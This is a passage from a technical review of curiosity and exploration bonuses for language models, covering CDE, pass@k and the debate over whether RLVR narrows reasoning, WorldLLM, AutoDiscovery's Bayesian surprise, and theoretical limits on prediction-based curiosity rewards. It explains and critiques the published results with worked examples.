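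Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show flaws once a system optimises against it, and they suggest correcting it with regular human feedback. That would make the model imitate human taste more closely, but it would not correct the blind spots in human taste.

Still, exploring without a prior greatly reduces success. When Lu and colleagues replaced all of GPT-4's decisions with random choices or fixed rules, success in the two longer games fell to between 0% and 4%. The children in the Berkeley study show a milder form of the same trade-off. They matched the adults on information gain but made less progress, perhaps because they had a weaker sense of which actions would work.

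How much the prior hides also depends on which decisions the language model controls. In OMNI, the language model chooses the task but the agent works out how to do it. The agent can therefore still discover methods nobody had in mind, as Motif's agents did with their hallucinated Oracle. In Intelligent Go-Explore, the language model also chooses the actions, which leaves less room for such surprises.

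Designers can reduce the risk by making some choices random. Even at the end of training, MAGELLAN picks a fifth of its goals at random. Since four in five of Little-Zoo's goals are impossible, this wastes about 16% of the agent's attempts, but it gives the agent a chance to find kinds of goal it would have ignored based on its predictions.

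## CDE: curiosity bonuses in training language models to reason

OMNI and Intelligent Go-Explore use a language model to direct exploration without changing the model, whereas CDE (curiosity-driven exploration) trains the language model itself. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve maths problems and tested two bonuses, one for answers to which the model gave a low probability and one for reasoning whose success was hard to predict. The model explores the range of answers it could write rather than a maze or game, and some researchers deny that rewarding this is curiosity.

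### Training on answers that a program can check

CDE modifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code with unit tests. The model writes its reasoning and an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program then gives a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

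GRPO, the algorithm in the ECHO experiments, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

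This procedure tends to narrow the range of answers a model tries. Suppose the model solves a problem by one method in 20% of its attempts and by another in 2%. In eight attempts, the common method has an 83% chance of appearing at least once and the rare one has a 15% chance. Training therefore usually reinforces the common method first, which makes it even more common. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the rare method tends to become rarer, even though it is also correct.

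### What pass@k measures

Researchers track this narrowing with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.02$ of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@1 is 2%, pass@16 is 28% and pass@256 is 99.4%. Pass@$k$ measures how reliably the model solves the problem when $k$ is small, and comes closer to measuring whether it can solve it at all as $k$ grows.

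Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while the average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

### A bonus for improbable answers

Dai and colleagues first tried to count visits, as older curious agents do. They turned each answer into an embedding and sorted similar embeddings into the same cell, but most answers landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. So they used the model's own probabilities instead. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, the bonus is

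$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This is the average surprisal of the model's own writing. Dai and colleagues call it a perplexity bonus, since perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. They add it to the checker's reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\Big)$$

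The weight $\omega_t$ changes during training. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 3$, the bonus cannot exceed a third of the reward, which keeps the model from earning a positive reward for improbable nonsense. The table shows the calculation for four answers with $\omega_t = 1$.

| Answer | Typical probability per token | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
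| Correct | 0.6 | 0.33 (at the cap) | 1.33 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.33 (at the cap) | −0.67 |

The reward is highest for an unusual correct answer and lowest for a confident mistake. Dai and colleagues prove that training then works as intended: among correct answers, the more improbable ones gain more in relative terms, and among wrong answers, the more probable ones lose more. The proof assumes an idealised update that can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately, whereas a real network has to adjust all its answers through the same weights. Under that assumption, the result follows almost directly from the form of the reward.

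The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, but GRPO then subtracts the group's average. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, and four confident answers get a reward of −0.89 while four improbable ones get −0.67, their advantages are −1 and +1, so training makes the improbable wrong answers more likely. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from this problem. Discouraging confident mistakes could be useful, but the bonus alone determines what the model learns from problems like this.

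The older entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over many tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token it picks. The surprisal is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one, and it averages 0.33 over many picks. Before the cap, the perplexity bonus is therefore about as large as an entropy bonus on average, but it is larger for improbable answers and small for confident mistakes.

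### A bonus for disagreement about success

The other bonus works with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict from a partly written answer what reward it will end up with. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, called heads, and trained each on a random share $\zeta$ of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions $V_1, \dots, V_K$:

$$B_{\text{critic}} = \mathrm{std}_j\,\big[V_j(q, o_{\le t+1})\big]$$

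This resembles the ensemble disagreement in Plan2Explore, except that the heads predict whether the answer will turn out right instead of what the agent will observe next. The bonus goes into the advantage of each token, again with a cap:

$$\hat A_t = A_t + \omega_t \min\!\Big(\frac{|A_t|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{critic}}\Big)$$

The theoretical claim is that this disagreement amounts to counting. Dai and colleagues consider a simplified environment whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features $\phi$. As data accumulate, they argue, the disagreement approaches

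$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}}\;\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If every state has a feature of its own, the last factor becomes $1/\sqrt{N(s)+\lambda}$, which is nearly the visit-count bonus.

When $\zeta = 1$, every head trains on all the data and the constant in front is zero. The main runs with two and four heads used this setting, so any disagreement between heads in those runs must have come from something the theorem leaves out, such as different starting weights. The choice of $\zeta$ made little difference to accuracy. With 16 heads, the average score was 48.6% when each head trained on half the data and 48.4% when each trained on all of it.

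Measurements during training support the claim better than the theorem does. The heads' outputs differed less from one another as training went on, and less on training problems than on unfamiliar questions.

### Results on competition maths

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, for 300 steps on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on four sets of problems, the hardest of which came from AIME, an American competition for school students. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over 16 attempts except on MATH.

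| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO, 2 heads | 83.2 | 63.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 46.6 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

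The perplexity bonus also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. Using four heads raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 33.7% to 45.5% but left it about the same on AIME 2024.

The effect of the perplexity bonus depended heavily on timing. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as GRPO without a bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then cut it abruptly.

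These gains are small compared with the noise in such tests. For *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with GRPO on nearly the same problems and tested the trained model on AIME 2025 six times. Its scores ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%, a spread of 2.9 points, while CDE's gain on that benchmark was 2.5 points. The perplexity bonus helped on all four benchmarks, so luck is a less likely explanation, but Dai and colleagues give no error bars.

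The low scores before training are also misleading. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.1% for the untrained model on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, when they used a different prompt and allowed longer answers. Much of the jump from 23.1% to 87.3% therefore probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers and present them in the form the checker accepts.

### Calibration collapse

Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so the model's confidence gave some indication of which answers were correct. The gap then shrank and vanished. Dai and colleagues call this "calibration collapse". They suspect the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer.

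With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. This could be useful, because some methods use a model's confidence to choose among several answers. But the bonus acts directly on the quantity Dai and colleagues measured, since penalising confident mistakes more heavily ought to raise the perplexity of wrong answers. The evidence would be stronger if the model's confidence also helped pick out correct answers to new problems.

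### Entropy and internal representations

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, reward uncertainty token by token. They noticed that entropy was high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its own work. In the code they published, the advantage of each token becomes

$$A_t + \min\!\Big(\alpha H_t,\; \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

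where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that point. Training treats $H_t$ as a fixed number, so the model doesn't learn to raise its entropy. It learns more from the tokens where it was uncertain, and as it grows more confident about them, the extra term shrinks. After 2,000 steps the model had an entropy of 0.17, compared with 0.34 without the term. A bonus meant to encourage exploration thus left the model less random, although its answers were longer and it checked its work more often.

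For a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the entropy term raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 10.7% to 11.8% and pass@256 from 50.0% to 53.3%. The untrained model also had a pass@256 of 50.0%. Cheng and colleagues say their method exceeds the base model's ceiling, but the difference is one problem out of 30. On AIME 2024, the term raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 56.7%, still below the untrained model's 66.7%.

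Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward answers that differ from the model's other attempts at the same problem. Their method, RepExp, averages the model's internal activity over an answer, compresses it to a list of 512 numbers, $h$, and computes

$$b_i = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j} h_j h_j^\top$$

This has the same form as the expression under the square root in CDE's counting theorem. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and each of eight attempts has a list of length 1. If seven lists are identical and the eighth points in an entirely different direction, the seven earn 0.125 each and the eighth earns 0.5. Dai and colleagues had rejected such methods because they took too much computation and were poor at telling answers apart. Compression reduces the computation, and the results suggest that a model's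 internal activity does reflect useful differences between answers if it is measured well.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did in 256. Its answers also tended to be less probable under the original model than the GRPO-trained model's answers were.

Tuyls and colleagues also tested the measure without training, using it to choose which answers to send to the checker. It helped strong models most and sometimes hurt weak ones. It failed when they made the model's output very random, probably because incoherent answers also look novel, a form of the noisy-TV problem in which the model itself produces the noise.

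These experiments don't show which signal is best, because each used different models and training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found no shared benchmark for such bonuses. It also warns that CDE's bonus can reward unusual wording instead of useful exploration. RepExp should be less prone to this if two phrasings of the same argument produce similar internal activity.

### Does training extend what a model can solve?

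CDE's results stop at 16 attempts per problem, so they don't show whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model cannot. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with far more attempts and started a long dispute. Models trained with RLVR did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them when both were given many. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

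Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that current training makes a model more reliable within limits set by its base model. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend those limits.

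In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that falling pass@256 scores hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

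When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. These updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. Chen and colleagues then built a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain was three problems out of 30, and the method roughly matched the base model on the other three benchmarks.

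They also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number stopped being solvable. But 256 failures do not prove that the base model could not solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

New ability and better reliability may not be entirely separate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chances of getting each step right multiply along a chain of reasoning. If a solution needs 40 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. Raising each step to 95% gives a success rate of about 13%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

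Other work suggests that the training method matters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects rare correct answers, and most of its advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could already sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training has no correct answers to reinforce on the hardest problems, but that a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that training mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

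In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the training gain from the narrowing. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so imitating the signs of reflection was not enough.

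| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination keeps nearly all of the gain in reliability and beats the trained model at 256 attempts, so a model can become more accurate without becoming as narrow as the trained model. Its lead over the base model there is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. It also requires running both models at every token.

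Most of the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of standard training, but not the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit. Exploration bonuses seem useful mainly for keeping rare correct answers that training would otherwise lose. Nearly all of these experiments used fairly small models and maths problems, so they provide little evidence about what longer training of larger models can achieve.

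### Five conditions for curiosity

In November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues proposed five conditions for calling a language-model agent curious, and named CDE as an example of a method with the wrong target. Its perplexity bonus measures how improbable the model's own output is, so a model can earn a larger bonus by varying its answers, without learning anything about how an environment responds.

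| Condition | What it requires | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predictions of how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | Record predictions before the agent acts, then score them |
| Update from interaction | Predictions that improve within an episode because of what the agent observes | Compare with an agent that did not receive the observations |
| Act to learn | Choosing actions for what they are expected to teach | Remove the intrinsic reward and see if the preference for informative actions disappears |
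| Retain the improvement | Knowledge that outlasts the model's current input | Clear the input, with and without erasing stored knowledge |
| Choose what to investigate | Setting its own questions | None given |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else has set. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues think the first four are achievable and cite as an example WorldLLM, which keeps and revises written hypotheses.

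Amayuelas and colleagues answer three alternative views. They accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, but argue that it cannot meet the next two by itself. Another view is that agents with tools already explore, since they run commands and see the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and point to evidence that agents often ignore what they find. The third view is that reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its weights. They reply that this happens between training episodes, too late to affect the agent's next action in the current one.

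This last reply fairly describes a model after training, when its weights no longer change, but it is less convincing as a criticism of CDE. A model answering a maths problem gets no feedback until the end, so no bonus could make its predictions improve along the way, as this kind of curiosity requires.

The criticism of the perplexity bonus is sound, but it leaves out the other half of CDE, the critic. When a model solves a maths problem, each step only adds the token it has just written to the text, so the only response it cannot work out in advance is the checker's verdict. The critic's heads learn from past verdicts to predict this one, and their disagreement influences what the model writes next. The critic therefore comes close to meeting the first and third conditions, although the environment it predicts has only two possible responses.

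For CDE's results, this dispute is almost entirely about the word "curiosity". Dai and colleagues' accuracy gains would be just as large, and just as uncertain, if they had called the method a diversity bonus. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves grant that varied output helps by broadening a search.

The distinction matters more for predicting how such bonuses will work elsewhere. Rewarding varied answers can bring out a solution that the model already produces once in a thousand attempts. But to learn how an unfamiliar program behaves or where a file is, the model has to use the environment's responses, as the terminal agents did in the ECHO experiments. One could test this by training two copies of a model on unfamiliar software, one with CDE's perplexity bonus and the other with a reward for improving its predictions of what the software will do. If Amayuelas and colleagues are right,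 the second should do better on tasks that depend on facts neither copy had learned beforehand.

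## WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery: surprise measured by the language model

CDE's perplexity bonus measures how improbable a model's output is under that same model. In two other systems from 2025, a language model makes predictions about something outside itself, and the agent earns reward where those predictions fail. In WorldLLM, the model predicts events in a small text game. In AutoDiscovery, it predicts whether a scientific hypothesis is true, and the system then tests the hypothesis on real data. Neither system changes the language model's weights. In 2026, researchers at Google proved limits on how good a curiosity reward built from such a frozen model's predictions can be.

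### WorldLLM's three components

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses a text game much like the Little-Zoo game in the MAGELLAN experiments. The agent can walk to an object, carry up to two objects and release them onto another. Water turns a seed into a plant. A baby cow needs one plant to grow up, and a baby elephant needs two. The agent has no task and earns no extrinsic reward.

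The first component, the Statistician, is a small language model, Phi-3-mini. Its prompt contains the current state $s$, the action $a$ and a written list of hypotheses $H$ about how the game works. It uses these to assign a probability to each possible description $s'$ of what happens next.

The second component, the Scientist, is the same model with a different prompt. It reads 150 recent events, the current hypotheses and the events they predicted worst, and then writes a new list. WorldLLM scores each list by how probable it makes the recent events:

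$$\text{score}(H) = \sum \log p(s' \mid s, a, H)$$

A new list always replaces the current one if it scores better. If it scores worse, it replaces the current one with probability $e^{\text{score(new)} - \text{score(current)}}$, which is 37% for a score one point lower and under 1% for a score five points lower. This is the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample hypotheses according to how probable the evidence makes them. The algorithm is guaranteed to sample this way only if a move from one list to another is proposed as often as the reverse move. A language model can't be expected to meet this condition, so WorldLLM's updating is only roughly Bayesian.

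The third component, the Experimenter, is a small network that learns by reinforcement learning which events to collect. Levy and colleagues compared three intrinsic rewards. One was surprisal, $-\log p(s' \mid s, a, H_t)$. Another was learning progress, computed as the change in an event's log probability when the hypotheses change:

$$r = \big|\log p(s' \mid s, a, H_t) - \log p(s' \mid s, a, H_{t-1})\big|$$

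The last reward averaged learning progress over six types of event, which the researchers had defined by hand.

### Why prediction error beat learning progress

Each run had 400 rounds with five proposed lists per round, and the researchers repeated it with eight random seeds. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved the Statistician's predictions over the whole run. A score of 1 means perfect prediction throughout, and 0 means no improvement over a prompt without hypotheses.

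| Experimenter | Walking to an object | Picking up one object | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Surprisal | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress | 0.98 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written policy matching the test | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

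Plain learning progress did worse than random actions on everything except walking. The reward is zero unless the hypotheses have changed since the last round, and they soon stopped changing in most rounds. The Scientist's acceptance rate fell from about 20% of proposals to 2%, so with five proposals per round, the chance of any change fell from about two in three to one in ten. Without a reward to guide it, the agent went back to walking aimlessly, which left the Scientist with little else to explain.

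Averaging by type helped because it carried old rewards forward, but the right amount to carry forward was hard to find. The agent repeatedly improved and collapsed when the amount was too small, and kept pursuing rewards for progress it had made long before when it was too large.

Surprisal gave the agent a steady signal and suited the game well. The game's rules are fixed, so there is no noise to attract the agent. More advanced events also take more words to describe, which tends to make their descriptions less probable under a language model. This is partly why the agent was drawn to growing elephants. Levy and colleagues do not expect surprisal to increase with how advanced an event is in more complex environments.

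### What the written hypotheses were worth

A good hypothesis should also make the true outcome more probable than the alternatives. Levy and colleagues measured how often the true outcome was among the Statistician's three most probable. With hypotheses from the surprisal runs, this rate rose from 0% to 74% for growing plants and from 0% to 29% for big herbivores. But it reached only 2% for small herbivores, and it fell from 100% to 67% for picking up one object. The researchers examined one case, growing a plant, and found that the hypotheses had raised the probability of every possible outcome, including the wrong ones.

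The same model scored 100% on every event type after fine-tuning on the same events. The researchers hoped written hypotheses would transfer better, so they changed the game's wording, for example from "You are standing on the water" to "The water is beneath you". With WorldLLM's hypotheses, the model then got none of the growing events right. The fine-tuned model still got 7% for plants, 21% for small herbivores and 67% for big ones.

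The hypotheses help explain the failure. A published list from a surprisal run is mostly a transcript of actions and results, such as going to the water and then standing on it. It gave the Statistician examples to copy that were useless once the wording changed. A list from another run contained general rules, though some mentioned bears and wolves, which the game does not have.

A stronger Scientist would probably help, since a larger model's proposals were accepted more often in preliminary tests. More accepted proposals would also mean more learning progress to reward. Amayuelas and colleagues, who count WorldLLM as curious, note that people defined its space of hypotheses. The prompt does reveal a lot, since it lists every kind of object and explains that releasing one onto another can transform it.

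### AutoDiscovery: belief before and after an experiment

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to scientific data. The system receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. It proposes an experiment (a statistical analysis) and a hypothesis about the result, then writes and runs the code and reviews the output.

To measure surprise, the system asks GPT-4o $n = 30$ times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose it answers "true" $k$ times before and $k'$ times after. The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1:

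$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k) \\
\text{after:}\quad & \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k + k',\; 1 + (n - k) + (n - k'))
\end{aligned}
$$

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first. This is the information-gain reward from the start of the report, applied to one written hypothesis at a time. In the original version, a result counted as surprising only if the mean belief, which is $a/(a+b)$ for $\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)$, crossed 0.5.

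Suppose GPT-4o outputs "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after it. The belief moves from Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 25/32 or 0.78, to Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 28/62 or 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is 7.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the result counts as surprising. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Bayesian surprise (nats) | Counts as surprising? |
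|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | yes |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.0 | no |
| 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.5 | no |
| 14 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.2 | yes |

Because of the cut-off, the last case earns the reward although the belief hardly moved, while the second earns nothing despite a much larger change. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in mean belief.

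The size of the surprise also depends on how many times the system asks the model. With 60 questions each time instead of 30, and the same proportions of answers, the first case would give 15.3 nats, though GPT-4o would have received no new information. Repeated answers from one model are not independent pieces of evidence. In the revised version, the researcher has to set how much weight the results get relative to the earlier belief.

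Agarwal and colleagues defend the explicit formula with a small test. GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its stated belief dropped to 0.51, as if the earlier belief had been discarded, while the formula gave 0.74. The test shows that GPT-4o combines old and new evidence badly. But if the hypothesis is simply true or false and the facts are equally strong, they should cancel out and leave the belief at 0.96. The formula's 0.74 makes sense only if the belief is about how often evidence supports the hypothesis.

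### Searching through 500 hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. To decide where to add the next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis $H$ gets the score

$$\frac{\text{surprising results in the branch below } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

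where $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how much to explore. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has neglected.

The researchers tested AutoDiscovery on 21 real datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared its tree search with four alternatives that used the same GPT-4o agent: proposing every hypothesis independently, following a single chain, always extending the best branch, and keeping the best eight candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that counted as surprising, and it found the most on 17 of the datasets. With the reasoning model o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, it no longer did better than always extending the best branch.

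These comparisons use GPT-4o's own surprise as the score, so Agarwal and colleagues also collected human ratings. They took 1,620 hypotheses from searches with four different rewards, and three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject rated each one.

| What the search rewarded | Human surprise | Human interest | Usefulness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
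| GPT-4o calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring how much GPT-4o's belief changed thus predicted human surprise far better than asking GPT-4o whether it was surprised. However, people found the results of all four searches about equally interesting and useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness is too vague to guide a search, which challenges systems like OMNI. An equally good interpretation is that surprising people did not make the findings more worthwhile.

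The raters came from an online panel, and the paper's term "domain experts" overstates their expertise. The human surprise score was 0.62 among those most familiar with the data. The overall score of 0.67 is higher than the score for any of the three familiarity groups, so it cannot be a simple average of them.

A surprising result can also be wrong. In checks on 175 hypotheses from one dataset, about 98% of the experiments were valid and faithfully coded, but the checks did not cover whether the findings would hold in new data. Most surprises were cases where GPT-4o had believed a hypothesis and the data failed to support it. A real effect can easily be missed in a small dataset, and one of the published analyses had only 80 brain donors. Testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset will also produce flukes, and a reward for unexpected results favours them, which resembles the noisy-TV problem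 except that the noise is in the sample.

### Surprises that earlier results had already implied

AutoDiscovery asked GPT-4o for its belief in each hypothesis as if the search had found nothing so far. If an early experiment showed that income predicts savings, a later one showing the same for a subgroup could still count as a surprise. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly point out that the results stay in the search tree and do not update a model.

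The AutoDiscovery team measured the problem in a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026). They showed experts each hypothesis with the five most similar earlier findings. The experts judged these findings informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. The team then gave GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its belief about each hypothesis. Across five datasets, the average number of surprises per run fell from 85.1 to 53.3. The lower figure includes new surprises that the earlier results created, equal to 16% of the original number.

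Using the corrected surprise as the search reward barely changed how many of these surprises the system found. The system still picked at random among the hypotheses already written for each branch. When the researchers had it skip hypotheses that earlier results had largely settled and prefer those least similar to any tested before, it found 31% more surprises. But the filter and the final score used similar belief estimates, so some of the increase comes from that overlap. The increase would be more convincing if experts also judged more of the results to be new.

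### What a frozen model's predictions leave out

Both systems approximate information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues studied how good such approximations can be when a frozen model learns only from its input. They assumed an ideal predictor, whose probabilities exactly match Bayesian reasoning. Even with this predictor, surprisal rewards irreducible noise as well as information gain, as in the example of the coin on screen A. WorldLLM's game has no such noise, so an ideal predictor's surprisal would have been the right reward.

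To avoid the noise, Elmoznino and colleagues proposed rewarding an observation $s_t$ for how much it helps the model predict everything that comes later:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \Big[\log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t)\Big]$$

Pure coin flips earn nothing, because seeing one doesn't help predict the next. But the reward has a bias of its own. They proved that its expected value is

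$$I(s_t; \theta \mid h) \;+\; I(s_t; s_{t+1} \mid \theta, h, a_t) \;-\; I(s_t; \theta \mid h, \text{later actions and observations})$$

Here $h$ is the history before $s_t$, and $\theta$ is the unknown rules of the environment. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the first term is the information gain. The last term is what $s_t$ would still add to the agent's knowledge of the rules after all the later observations. It makes the reward too small, but it shrinks as the episode gets longer and the later observations reveal the rules on their own. The middle term makes the reward too large when $s_t$ helps predict the next observation even for an agent that already knows all the rules, and it does not shrink with a longer episode.

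Suppose a lamp has a 10% chance of switching between on and off at each step, and the agent knows this. The agent has nothing left to learn, so the information gain is zero. Surprisal still averages 0.47 bits per step. The summed reward is 0.21 bits, because seeing the lamp's current state helps the agent predict the next one. In the *World Discovery Models* experiments, the same effect kept agents that looked only a step or two ahead focused on the wandering object.

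Changing the reward formula cannot fix this in general. Imagine one lamp that always switches with probability 25%, and another whose switching probability is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. The ideal model predicts the first step of both lamps identically, so a reward computed from that prediction alone is the same on average. But the agent learns nothing from the first lamp, while one step of the second gives it 0.17 bits of information about that lamp's switching probability. A longer stretch of observations would distinguish these two lamps, but Elmoznino and colleagues prove that any finite reward built from the model's predictions fails to distinguish some other pair.

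An infinitely long episode would not be enough either for rewards that compare predictions with and without an observation. The comparison must also skip an ever-longer stretch after the observation, until the old state no longer affects the environment. Sequence models are poorly suited to predicting across such gaps.

### Why independent trials are easier

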